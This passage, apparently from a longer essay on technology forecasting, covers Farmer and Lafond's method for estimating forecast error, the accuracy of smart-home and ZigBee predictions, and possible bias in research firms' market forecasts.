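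A forecaster with enough past data can estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a method for the cost of a technology. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady average amount plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average change + shock

Using logarithms makes the changes proportional, so a fall from $100 to $90 counts the same as a fall from $10 to $9. To forecast, they took the latest cost and extended the average change. The shocks add up instead of cancelling out, so the forecast becomes less certain with every year. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in the logarithm is

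K × √[ (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m) ]

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes and t is the number of years ahead. The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The t²/m comes from uncertainty about the average change, which shrinks as the forecaster gets more data.

If yearly shocks are typically about 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Years ahead | Typical error factor with 5 past changes | Typical error factor with 20 past changes |
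|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.51 |

A ten-year forecast based on 20 years of data is likely to be slightly more accurate than a five-year forecast based on five years of data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date with only the data available then and comparing it with what followed. They made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as expected from the model, once it allowed for shocks in one year to carry over into the next. They could then attach probabilities to forecasts, such as an estimated 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

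The test slightly favored the method because it excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies after their whole histories showed no statistically significant fall in cost. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which costs would keep falling.

They tested only costs, but a forecaster could apply the same reasoning to shipments with at least five years of counts, because the formula needs at least four yearly changes. ABI had no such counts for ZigBee in August 2004, so it couldn't calculate an average change to extend or estimate the shocks.

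By early 2009, five annual counts showed shipments of ZigBee and related chips growing from about 0.5 million in 2004 to 15 million in 2008, an average factor of 2.3 a year. Extending that growth for six years gives about 2.5 billion chips in 2014. The formula puts the typical error factor at about 18, so the likely range runs from roughly 135 million to 45 billion. The actual figure of 206 million falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that a chip maker could hardly have used it to plan a factory. ABI's forecast at the time, 499 million, was much closer than the extended trend.

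Costs can keep falling by a similar percentage for decades, but sales usually follow an S-curve. For shipments, the method therefore works best over short periods in large, established markets. In 2006, a few years of smartphone shipment counts would have given a usable range for the next year or two but a very wide one for 2010.

Farmer and Lafond recommended using the method alongside expert judgement. In a new market, forecasters have little besides judgement to go on, so a forecast that reflects the uncertainty will give a very wide range.

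### Were 73% of smart home predictions right?

In 2019 Legal & General, a British insurer, published a study of 150 predictions about smart homes made since 1988. Its researchers collected the predictions from more than 50 sources, including newspapers, computer magazines, industry reports and a book by Bill Gates. They classed each predicted technology as not possible, possible but not widespread, or widespread. Tech.co reported the main result under the headline *Study: 73% of Smart Tech Predictions Are Now Reality* (2019).

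nextpit's *70% of smart home predictions since 1988 are now possible* made clear that the 73% covered everything that was technically possible, whether or not many people had it. It also reported that 64% of the predictions were widespread. Both articles said that, of the predictions that had come true, 64% did so within the predicted time. The same list therefore gives three success rates:

| What counts as success | Predictions out of 150 | Share |
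|---|---|---|
| The technology is possible | About 110 | 73% |
| The technology is widespread | About 96 | 64% |
| The technology is possible and arrived on time | About 70 | 47% |

The middle figure is doubtful, because nextpit may have repeated its 64% punctuality figure by mistake. The 47% is the fairest of the three to compare with dated forecasts, though it still counts a technology that arrived on time but that hardly anyone used.

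The study's idea of a smart home was also very broad. The successful predictions included job websites, cloud storage, contactless payments and people working while travelling. All the predictions about work were at least technically possible, compared with only 40% of those about wellbeing. Predicted changes to cooking and chores, which are closer to home automation, were the least likely to have become widespread.

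Tech.co reported that none of the 150 predictions foresaw the smartphone. In several, people would control the home from a television or a personal computer. A success rate leaves out this kind of failure because it counts only the predictions that people made. IDC and others were forecasting hundreds of millions of smartphones by 2006, so the people writing about homes missed something that other forecasters saw.

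Journalists could be just as generous when they checked one prediction at a time. Around 2000, the consultant Tim Bajarin predicted that by 2009 people would wear computers and use them to get information anywhere. In 2009, Fox News counted this as a success because people had iPhones, although they carried them instead of wearing them. A stricter judge would have called the prediction half right. In the same article, Fox News was harder on Lance Travis of AMR Research, who had said in 2000 that homes would be "completely wired". Fox News noted that most people still had no smart fridge and that whole-house controls cost thousands of dollars.

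Forecasters who grade their own predictions tend to report high accuracy. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, found that he and his colleagues had been about 67% accurate, while Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. Hines then graded Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations using a deliberately strict standard and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000. Another 25% were close, and counting them would have raised the rate to 74%, almost the same as Legal & General's.

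Different scoring may also explain part of a wider disagreement about futurists, since a forecaster can easily be right about what will become feasible but wrong about when. *Futurism's Track Record* judged futurists much better than conventional opinion at seeing what would become technically feasible, though often too optimistic about dates. The programmer Dan Luu checked many past predictions in detail in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and concluded that the record was quite bad.

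### Who bought the forecasts

Research firms had paying clients among both sellers and buyers of the new technology. A chip maker had some reason to welcome a high forecast, because it could use one to attract investors. A bank or shop would lose money if it bought equipment because of a forecast that was too high. If firms had simply told clients what they wanted to hear, those that mainly advised buyers should have been more cautious. Celent advised banks, but its 2001 forecast was still probably more than five times too high. A high forecast can also help sell advice to a bank, though, because the bank may fear losing customers to phone companies.

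All 16 forecasts of new markets were too high, which could have happened even if every analyst believed their own number. Research firms had little reason to cover a technology they expected to fail, so the published forecasts probably came from the firms most hopeful about each product. Without that selection, the result would suggest bias, because honest errors should fall on both sides. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

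People who weren't selling the technology made similar mistakes. The European retailers Forrester interviewed in 2001 would have had to pay for new terminals, yet they forecast mobile payments about 20 years too early. Safaricom had a commercial reason to talk up M-PESA, but its first plan was far too low. A company may prefer a modest internal plan that its managers can beat, even when it would give investors a higher forecast.

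Revisions are a better test of bias than single forecasts. Analysts who use all the available information should raise forecasts about as often as they cut them, because if they can foresee a cut, they should make it now. PYMNTS showed that NFC forecasts fell year after year. Readers could have predicted the next cut, so the forecasts were statistically biased.

That does not establish a motive, because an analyst can copy another firm's bad number in good faith. Farmer and Lafond listed shared information, herding and vested interests as reasons expert opinion can be biased. They cited American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power, which stayed too low by a factor of about three for several decades. If firms copied one another in the 2000s, the 16 forecasts provide much less evidence than 16 independent forecasts would.

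In 2004, In-Stat announced figures only from its aggressive forecast for ZigBee radio chips, which is the clearest sign that publicity affected the numbers. The announcement misled anyone who relied on it, though not necessarily clients, who could also read the conservative forecast.

Some forecasters think that accuracy is the wrong test. John Vanston, who chaired a forecasting firm in Texas, argued that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions. He pointed out that people often act to prevent an unwelcome forecast from coming true. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also held that a successful forecast need not be accurate. This is a good defence of a warning about a shortage or an attack, but it rarely excuses an inaccurate sales forecast. A company that expects 80 million sales and gets 5 million has usually made a worse decision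 because it believed the forecast.

Weak checking probably hurt accuracy as much as bad motives did. Muehlhauser found that the sponsors of even the best-known long-range forecasts had apparently never scored them. Research firms sometimes reviewed their own predictions, but they chose the definitions and seldom published the results. An analyst who expected an outsider to check the forecast would have had more reason to be careful, whatever the client wanted to hear.

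Comparing the reports that firms sold to clients with their press releases could separate some of the bias from honest error. Lower figures in the reports would mean that the firms were exaggerating in public. If the figures were the same, the analysts probably believed them, and the errors more likely came from poor data, copying and too much faith in new products.
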